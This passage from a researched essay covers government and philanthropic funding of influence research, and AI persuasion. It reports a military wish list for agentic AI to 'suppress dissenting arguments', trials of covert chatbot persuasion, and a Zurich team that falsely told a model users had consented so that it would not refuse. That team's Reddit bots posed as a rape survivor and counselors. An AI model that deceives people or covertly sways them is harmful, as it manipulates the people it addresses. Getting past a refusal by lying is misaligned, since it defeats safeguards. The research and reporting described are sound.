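Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who held Minerva grants, describes how the managers acted on the Academies' advice. They held the annual review next to the Pentagon, with military staff in the audience, and paired university scholars with teachers at military colleges. Researchers joined working groups on violent extremism and autonomous weapons. These changes probably made the program more useful to its sponsor, but they also weakened a common defense of it, that basic research stays at a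 distance from military decisions.

### The end of Minerva

On March 7, 2025, the department announced that it was dropping 91 social science studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year, according to NTD's *Pentagon Discontinues 91 Studies Related to Climate Change, Other Topics* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the subjects were not Pentagon priorities. The official release, reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), said the department was "scrapping its social science research portfolio" to save money and concentrate on technologies for national defense. Applicants for the next round of Minerva grants had submitted full proposals by the deadline a week earlier.

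Along with about 75 Minerva awards, the department's list of canceled awards contains 13 education grants, worth about $42 million in total and mostly for teaching civics. The blog Free Government Information reprinted some of the canceled awards' titles but could not find one of them, "Democracy Quest," among Minerva's projects because it was a $5.7 million civics education grant to Indiana University. One of the smaller education grants went to the American Institutes for Research, the nonprofit that took over Camelot's old office in 1969.

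Climate change got most of the attention, but the listed cuts also ended much research on covert influence and on AI. These are the largest such projects for which the list gives a figure.

| University | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Disinformation, adversaries' influence operations and how groups form | $4.0 million |
| Pennsylvania | The language of parasocial influence (one-sided attachment to public figures) and extremism | $4.0 million |
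| Duke | Randomized trials of the impact of generative AI | $3.5 million |
| Massachusetts Lowell | Possible futures of AI and how to govern it | $2.8 million |
| Princeton, with Cardiff in Britain | Manipulation and information threats from hostile states | $2.6 million |
| Oxford | Malign influence campaigns on social media | $2.1 million |

The amounts are the full value of each award, and some teams had already spent part of the money. The Princeton project was only seven months old. When the Department of Defense (2024) announced it, officials described a growing threat to democracies from hostile influence campaigns. A British research council added £2.87 million for the Cardiff team.

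Evans lost three projects, including one on AI policy. The department told Evans's team that the work "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities". Evans is an interested party but makes a fair point about cost, since $30 million is tiny beside overruns of tens of billions on single weapons programs.

The closure reversed the usual Cold War pattern. Camelot ended in scandal, but much of its work continued under less conspicuous names. The program that closed in 2025 had followed the rules and caused no scandal, but its openness did not protect it inside the department. That openness left a public record of who received money and for what, information that historians of the Human Ecology Fund had to piece together from surviving financial files.

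### The National Science Foundation drops misinformation research

Scholars who lost Pentagon money for research on influence could not easily turn to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder. On April 18, 2025, six weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, the NSF said it was canceling awards that no longer matched its priorities, including awards on misinformation and disinformation. Researchers could not appeal the cancellations, and Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, counted more than 400 within days.

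The NSF said it stopped funding research on misinformation because the research could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens". Studying false claims does not by itself stop anyone from making them, so the concern makes more sense if it is about later use, for instance if officials relied on the findings to press social media companies to remove posts. Unlike an ethics board, a funder may weigh such distant effects.

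That reason is a poor fit for some of the research that scholars believe the NSF canceled under it. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people to understand AI. Fiesler got no official explanation and guessed that the grant was canceled because the project's summary contained the word "misinformation". It is unclear how much misinformation research ended that month, because an NSF program director told Miller and Zimmer that most of the canceled awards were in education and programs to widen access to science.

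### A disputed study of women in combat

The Pentagon still funds social research on questions it wants answered, including a current study of how effective women are in combat roles. Terrill (2026) reports in *Groups seek clarity on motive behind Pentagon’s study of women in combat* that in October 2026 several groups were suing for records of the study's scope, purpose, methods and expected use, citing concerns about Hegseth's views on the subject. Gellman and Wolfe (2026) report in *DOD taps Johns Hopkins APL to study women in combat roles* that later that month the Pentagon chose a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, which mainly does applied research for the government, to take over the study.

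The groups went to court for the kind of information that Camelot's planners had sent to scholars without being asked. The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the study's design could produce an answer the defense secretary would dislike. It does not show that the study is biased, but a sound result will be harder to believe if no outsider has seen the methods in advance.

### Software agents for influence operations

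*Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that the Special Operations Command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. The command's forces include the Army's main psychological operations units. The list included software for military information support operations, alongside cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons. To "increase the scale of influence operations", the command wanted a contractor to supply "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with little human instruction, or a team of language models with specialized roles.

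According to the document, events online move too fast for service members to keep up with an audience. It said such a program could let the command "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". Another stated aim was to "suppress dissenting arguments". Such software could in principle write a message, measure the response and change the next message within minutes, so each campaign would also be an experiment.

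The document is a wish list, so it doesn't show that the command bought anything or that such software would work. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups had used its tools for covert influence campaigns, and that none of the campaigns had been especially successful. Models have improved a great deal since then. American officials often describe Russian and Chinese AI propaganda as the greater danger, which also gives the United States a reason to want AI propaganda of its own.

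Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told Biddle that it develops and uses all its AI under the department's Responsible AI framework, "requiring human oversight and decision-making". The statement leaves out what the human would decide. Suppose a system writes 10,000 replies a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. At 100,000 replies it would take more than a hundred people, defeating the purpose of software meant to save staff time. An officer could instead approve the theme and the audience and let the agents choose the words. That would still involve human oversight, but nobody would check the replies for false claims before they appeared.

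*The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) also describes a demand among some practitioners for test ranges where specialists could simulate and refine influence operations before using them, much as armies test weapons. Guillory works for a company called MAD Warfare, so this is partly an industry view. The rules would depend on the test audience. If volunteers read the messages, the test would resemble ordinary research on people, with consent and perhaps an ethics board. If language models played the audience, nobody would need to consent, but the results would share the weakness of Simulmatics' voter types. If the command tried its messages on real foreign users, the Common Rule's exclusion for national security operations could apply.

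Researchers in the same field also develop defenses. From 2001 to 2003, Thompson worked on a Dartmouth College project that sought ways to detect this sort of manipulation. One of its cases was a 1999 stock fraud in which three people posted more than 500 deceptive messages about a defunct company, pushed its share price from cents to $15 and made $364,000. The Dartmouth team suggested comparing writing styles to detect when a few people had written hundreds of posts. AI agents that can write in many styles would make that method less reliable. Some of the awards the Pentagon canceled in 2025 addressed similar problems, including one at Arizona State University on forensic methods for understanding covert influence.

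### Whom the law protects

Federal law bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically allows it (10 U.S.C. 2241a). Pentagon policy also generally forbids campaigns aimed at American audiences, and Lessard said the command's online operations do not target the American public. Biddle points out that this is hard to guarantee on the internet. An agent arguing in English with users in Manila or Lagos may reach readers in Chicago, and another account can repeat its words there within seconds. The rule depends on whom the military intends to reach, so accidental exposure does not clearly break it.

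Foreign audiences have much less protection. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines from 2020 to discredit Chinese COVID-19 aid, including the Sinovac vaccine. The campaign used at least 300 fake accounts on Twitter (now X), many of which posed as Filipinos. The military later extended it to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it suggested to Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork products. The campaign ended in 2021. A senior defense official admitted to Reuters that the military had spread propaganda against China's vaccine in developing countries.

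The campaign's effect on vaccination is hard to isolate, partly because many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a dispute over a dengue vaccine in 2017. It was meant to damage China's reputation, but it may have led citizens of an American ally to go without a vaccine. Human operators ran it, so the oversight the command promises for AI would not have been enough to prevent it. The ban on domestic propaganda did not prevent it either, because the intended audience was abroad.

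## AI persuasion experiments and who pays for them

Special Operations Command wanted software that could argue with foreign audiences at a scale no human team could match. The best public evidence on how well that might work comes from experiments in which an AI system argues one side of an issue in a chat. A British government institute backed two of the largest, and a private philanthropy paid for a third. Chatbots changed opinions more than expert humans did when people had agreed to the conversation, but opinions barely changed when a chatbot worked its argument into everyday use over eight weeks.

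### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The chats averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group.

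Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest reported gain from post-training was 51 percent. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 of a point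 from the same method.

Results also varied across eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, 27 percent more. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to someone's personal details added less than half a point, which is surprising because much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns personal data.

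The extra facts were often wrong. The team used another model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The persuasion training also lowered accuracy in the open models by about 2 points.

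False claims don't seem to make AI models more persuasive. When researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where half of the study's ten authors worked, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones. That would still disappoint anyone who hoped honest persuaders would have an advantage.

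### AI against debaters and canvassers

The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

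The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
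|---|---|---|
| 132 random Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses AI's results from the coaching experiment alone, which were a little higher.

AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. This is strong evidence that AI can supply more argument in the time available, but it doesn't show that AI argues better sentence for sentence. The share of a partner's claims that were false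 had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Participants who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who chatted with AI gave 21.3 pence more. Canvassers normally speak to people, but here they had to type, which took away tone of voice and most other ways of building a relationship. The result applies best to text campaigns, which political parties and charities do run.

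In September 2026, the team contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Carl Hovland's wartime film study had found that some opinion effects grew over nine weeks, but none grew here.

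### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to the one people fear, in which a company secretly biases its chatbot. They built their own assistant, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

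- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, meaning regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 used the assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The assistant's hidden instruction was to raise basic income briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the talk had already turned to a subject such as jobs or taxes. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday topics.

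One survey question asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument changed the share of people supporting it by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and one open conversation changed it by 21. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its uncertainty range is −1.6 to 3.7 points. But covert argument had a small effect on a combined measure of three questions, just large enough to be statistically detectable.

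Covert persuasion failed partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even then, 40 percent never saw it. Those who did typically saw 54 words of it in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

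The rarity of these arguments only partly explains why the covert effect was smaller than the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues divided the covert effect by 51 percentage points, the increase in the share of people who received at least one such argument. The result estimates the effect on people who received such an argument because of the instruction, and it was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

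The gap between 21 points and 1 overstates the difference in one respect, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open one. The team dropped a planned survey four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. AI's effect faded in the British experiments, which suggests that much of this one would have faded too.

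The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. However, they sent about as many messages as the ordinary group, possibly because the researchers paid for ten conversations a week. A company that persuaded users covertly would risk losing customers, but the study can't show how many would leave.

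### What a point means

All three studies report results in points, but the units differ. The British policy experiments used the average on the 0 to 100 scale, so an effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that half moved 24 and the rest did not move. The American study's 21 points is a change in the share of people who said yes, and one point in the donation experiment equals one penny.

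On the 100-point scale used for the British results, the open conversation in the American study moved people about 12 points. This is converted from 0.49 of a step on a five-point scale, which has four steps from end to end. The shift is close to the roughly 13 points by which AI moved people in the British policy experiments, even though the country, topic and chatbots were different. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people about 1 point on the same scale. The 21-point figure is larger because many people needed to move only one step, between neutral and support, to count as having changed their vote.

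A 1-point shift is small, though larger than Kennedy's popular-vote margin in 1960. A manipulator would have difficulty achieving it, because the American researchers paid people to use the assistant ten times a week and even then may not have produced a shift.

### What paid volunteers can't show

Prolific participants earned about £12 an hour to stay in a text conversation, so the experiments measured the effects on people who were already paying attention, not how many people a campaign could get to talk with its chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote.

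Volunteers are also unusual. The American team emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The people in the final experiment voted more often than other registered voters and were more likely to be Democrats. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't show how the other 99.9 percent would have reacted.

In each trial, participants heard from only one persuader. Real campaigns have opponents, and Hovland's researchers found that people who had heard both sides were harder to persuade later. The trials also didn't test voices, faces or long relationships with a chatbot. Donating part of a £1 bonus is real behavior, but it is very different from voting. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, so attitude scores may be poor predictors of even small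 acts.

Velez and colleagues cite a 1959 article by Hovland among the earlier research on why effects are larger in experiments than in everyday life.

These limits may also lead people to underestimate some risks. *Can AI persuade us?*, on the University of Bath's policy blog, suggests that the main danger may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, which experiments on single conversations cannot measure.

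### Who paid and what they released

AISI is a British government research body that began work in November 2023. The two British papers name it in different ways. The 2026 paper thanks the institute for supporting the work, and five of its eight authors had posts there. The authors declared no competing interests. That is not improper, because the paper prints their affiliations under the title, but a reader who looked only at the declaration would miss the connection. The 2025 paper lists government-funded computing and support for one author from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity.

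Committees at Oxford and AISI approved both British studies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also approved the 2025 one. Participants gave informed consent, but the 2026 study did not tell them whether they were talking with a machine, because knowing could have changed how they responded to each kind of partner. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* indicates that most British people want to know this, and the institute's survey found majority support for AI systems disclosing that they are not human.

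Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the American study. Participants knew when they consented that they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about. Yale and Columbia both ruled the study exempt from full ethics review. The intervention lasted eight weeks, much longer than the single day described in federal guidance on the usual exemption for harmless experiments. The paper doesn't name the exemption the universities used. Because the money was private, the universities probably weren't bound by the federal rules and could apply their own.

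Companies also run such tests on their own products. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It builds on results that Google had already released with its Gemini 3 Pro model. The researchers measured how well a model manipulated people and how often it used manipulative tactics.

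| Study | Sponsor | Question | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | AISI staff, government computing, Leverhulme Trust | What makes a chatbot more persuasive? | Results, code and replication materials | Nothing stated |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AISI | Can AI out-persuade expert humans? | Results, data, code and 24 sample transcripts | All other transcripts |
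| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Does covert persuasion work in everyday use? | Results, analysis plan and the hidden instruction | No release of conversations announced |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Google | Can a model manipulate people harmfully? | First results with the model, more detail later | At first, how often the model tried to manipulate |

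Companies affect the research even when they don't pay for it. The British team could not retrain most commercial models directly because the developers don't release them, so it ran its most in-depth training experiments on open models. Outside researchers can test commercial models, but they usually can't see or change how they are trained.

### Do sponsors steer the questions?

AISI's agenda includes a program called "Human Influence", which covers open persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. The two British papers fit the first topic closely. The sponsor and the researcher were also often the same person. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author of both papers, held posts at Oxford and AISI, and the university's press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts,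 2025), called the first paper a joint study. The Navy and its psychologists had to adjust to each other through grant proposals, but AISI and these researchers had little adjusting to do.

An organization that assesses what AI systems can do is more likely to study how persuasive they are than how people learn to resist them. Other researchers do study resistance. David Rand, an author of the 2025 paper, also worked on a 2026 study that reported that a brief lesson about AI helps protect people from AI political persuasion. AISI has also published work beyond persuasion, including 2024 and 2025 research on whether people want chatbots to seem human and whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

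None of the four studies in the table examines what happens when a democratic government uses these methods on its own citizens or on foreigners. In its agenda, AISI discusses AI eroding people's autonomy and causing social instability but does not name the state as a possible persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues do list nation states, alongside corporations and political campaigns, among the actors who could gain power from persuasive AI.

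The standard experiment, though, doesn't owe its form to any of these sponsors. Hovland was comparing answers from treated and control groups in 1943, and an influential 2024 study used the same approach to test whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Coefficient Giving's grant also paid for a study whose main finding makes covert AI persuasion look less dangerous, a result an alarmed funder would have had little reason to order. Sponsors probably affect which topics get large samples more than they affect how researchers measure persuasion.

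### What the field leaves unmeasured

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (*Media and Communication*, 2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales trace the narrow measures to social psychology. They argue that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change in one person's attitude and measure it with surveys before and after. This assumes that a message acts on people much as a drug does, an idea that communication scholars have disputed for decades.

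Critics think the approach misses how people understand the chatbot. One person may see it as an expert and another as a mouthpiece for a company, so the same words can affect them differently. The treatment also varies between participants, because each reply depends on what the person has just typed and researchers control little beyond a paragraph of instructions.

Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from the public transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy study. Participants who were deeply committed to a theory often resisted the chatbot, and some dismissed it as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows", one told it. An average shift in belief would hide these people, and Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may even have strengthened the beliefs of some who resisted. They consider controlled experiments essential for establishing cause and effect, but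 want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and questions about what participants think the machine is.

The criticism about short follow-up is already out of date, since the American field experiment followed people for three months and the British one recontacted its participants after most of a year. The criticism about studying only individuals still holds, because none of the main trials tracked what participants later told their friends or families. Project Revere's coffee slogan changed as people passed it on, and Lazarsfeld thought that mass persuasion also needed face-to-face campaigning. If either finding applies to chatbots, the average shift in individual opinion could overstate or understate the effect on a town.

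### A security institute as patron

A government has good reasons to want this research. Foreign states and fraudsters can use the same models as everyone else, and the 2025 study showed that a small free model could match a leading commercial one after persuasion training. Officials who didn't know that might focus only on a few large companies. AISI has also avoided exaggerating the threat. Its summary said there was little evidence so far of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, and it repeated the doubts raised in the study about whether people would have these conversations outside a survey.

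Unlike the funders who hid their payments in the 1950s, AISI put its name on the research, took part in studies that obtained consent, and published results that critics can check. Some Cold War patrons, including the Navy and the planners of Project Camelot, were open too. But Johan Galtung thought Camelot's design took a side, whereas an experiment on whether AI can change minds about British policy doesn't.

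One limit on that defense is that AISI's partners include Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what AISI calls the national security community, and AISI warns in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. The warning covers all of AISI's work, including work on cyberattacks and weapons, so it may have little to do with persuasion, but outsiders have no way to tell.

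AISI's policy also bars it from sharing transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and because conversations labeled with how much each person's views changed could train a more persuasive model. The second reason is sound, since the 2025 study used its own conversations to train such a model. But the policy keeps thousands of labeled conversations held by a government institute from independent scholars as well as propagandists. Wardle and colleagues could examine how people resisted a chatbot only because another team had released its transcripts.

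## The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The people in the British and American chatbot trials had agreed to take part in research. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum without telling them that they were part of a study. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counselor. In the team's draft results, AI was far more persuasive than human commenters, but the team gave up plans to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment.

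### How the accounts worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has about 3.8 million members. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. These awards gave the team a ready-made measure of persuasion. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how software produced each comment. The software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. Language models then wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. According to the draft, a team member reviewed all the comments.

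For the personalized condition, a model used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess personal details. The team falsely told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team probably lied to keep the model from refusing the task.

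| Condition | What shaped the reply | Share that earned a delta | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | Training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | Whatever the commenter chose to write | 3% | 2–3% |

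The team began with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 were "shadow-banned", meaning that they still worked but other users could not see their posts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The team continued with the other 13. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

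Many comments relied on made-up personal histories. One account posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" to criticize Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a former surrogate mother, lawyers and veterans. The team later insisted that no comment had advocated a harmful position. But The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, so the human reviewers either missed that comment or let it through.

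*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. A language model labeled the comments, and people checked samples of the labels. About 43 percent of the comments claimed an identity, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. The release doesn't show which condition produced each comment, so nobody outside the Zurich team can tell whether the false identities came mainly from the personalized condition.

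### Why "three to six times" is weak evidence

The team assigned posts to the AI conditions at random, so comparisons among those conditions are reasonably sound. Personalization required profiling people from their past posts, which was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but it beat the generic version by only about 1 percentage point, well within the margin of error. The gain from personalization was similarly small in the large British study of 2025.

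The comparison with human commenters is much weaker. They weren't randomly assigned to posts but chose what to answer and how much effort to put in, and many probably wrote a quick objection without much hope of earning a delta. The AI accounts avoided posts about recent events and always submitted the best of 16 attempts. Some of the "human" comments may also have come from people using AI. The team did check that the speed of the AI's replies didn't explain its lead, and it credited a human comment with any delta awarded in the discussion beneath it.

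The team also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts it had commented on, keeping only the 478 that had not later disappeared from the forum. If people who resisted the arguments were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts would inflate AI's success rate. The Decoder's totals come to 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent, about half the average across the three conditions in the draft. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but we can't tell what the human rate would be if the team had counted it the same way.

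A delta also doesn't prove that someone changed their mind in any lasting way. Awarding one is a public courtesy in a forum whose members are supposed to be open to persuasion, and the team did not question anyone later. Even if every delta was sincere, the experiment compared people with software that was free to invent a relevant life story for any subject. A reader who awards a delta to a supposed rape survivor is partly responding to the claimed experience. Inventing such stories may be a fair imitation of a dishonest propagandist, which the team wanted to study, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than people.

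Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the Zurich experiment's main flaw by randomly assigning participants to human or AI persuaders, and AI still did better. The Zurich team was therefore probably right that AI can outperform most human commenters, but little evidence supports its estimate that AI was three to six times as persuasive.

The draft also claims that users never raised concerns about AI, and that networks of bots could therefore "seamlessly blend" into online communities. It doesn't mention that 21 of the team's 34 accounts were caught early on. The surviving accounts show that readers had trouble spotting the bots, but they don't show that a site's own detection would fail.

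### Advice the researchers could ignore

The university did review the study, and its committee saw the main problems in advance.

1. In April 2024 the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered a project on using AI to reduce polarization in political debate. The Reddit experiment was one of its four studies, and the only one that used AI bots.
2. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).
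3. The advice was not legally binding. The committee had no power to reject a study, and the university held the researchers responsible for carrying it out.
4. The lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment afterward, the university told Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.
5. The researchers had planned to test arguments based on values. During the experiment they switched to personalized and specially trained arguments without going back to the committee, according to the forum's moderators.
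6. On March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it.

The researchers and the university describe the review differently. The researchers said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. The university says the committee made recommendations. The researchers did not follow at least one of them, since they admitted breaking the forum's rules.

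The university also says none of its researchers or students were working on the project when the experiment ran, yet it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. If the researcher had already left, the warning may have had little practical effect.

If the Common Rule had covered the experiment, an American review board could have refused to approve it. The exemption for harmless interventions would not have applied because users had no warning, so the researchers would have needed a full waiver of consent.

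### Complaint, warning and legal threat

The moderators filed an ethics complaint asking the university to oppose publication, apologize publicly, review how the study was approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum. In a reply quoted in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the university reported the warning and promised closer scrutiny. It said that the committee could not legally stop publication, that the risks were "minimal," and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance.

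Unsatisfied, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on April 26. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Within days the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also said the ethics committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. The researchers at first defended the study but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". They never gave their names publicly, and one told a colleague about receiving dozens of death threats.

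The university announced an internal investigation. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal case when Swissinfo reported on it. As of December 2026, the results of the university's investigation and the outcome of Reddit's legal demands do not seem to be public. The promised stricter review is hard to judge because the university has not said whether the committee can now reject a study.

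*Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Reddit also announced tighter verification in May 2025 to keep out humanlike bots. In March 2026, Reddit began asking accounts that behave suspiciously to prove that a human runs them. Most users never see the check, and Reddit still allows people to write posts with AI unless a forum's moderators forbid it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. A similar experiment with better-disguised accounts might therefore still go undetected.

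### Did the team need to deceive people?

The researchers argued that the public needed to know how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. Earlier studies mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, unlike people who meet a propagandist's bot. The researchers therefore thought only an experiment on unaware people could show how people would react to such a bot. They also pointed out that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views.

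The moderators replied that researchers could learn about AI persuasion without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The moderators had also previously helped scholars who asked first, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. They admitted they would have refused this study.

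The OpenAI example only partly answers the researchers, because a test on archived posts can't show how live users react to a bot. Studies that asked for consent have since come closer to showing this. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week trial of covert persuasion, using software that also alerted the team to unsafe conversations so they could step in. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an even riskier test, in which AI promoted conspiracy theories. The participants knew they were talking to an AI system, had been told beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and received a structured correction before they left.

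The Zurich researchers were right that neither design fully reproduces a stranger lying to someone on the internet. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, thought they were "well-meaning" and right to worry about AI. But the value of a realistic experiment depends on whether it can answer its question. Dominique Sprumont, who leads another Swiss ethics commission, said, "Bad science is bad ethics." Without a proper human comparison, the experiment had a weak claim to an exception from consent.

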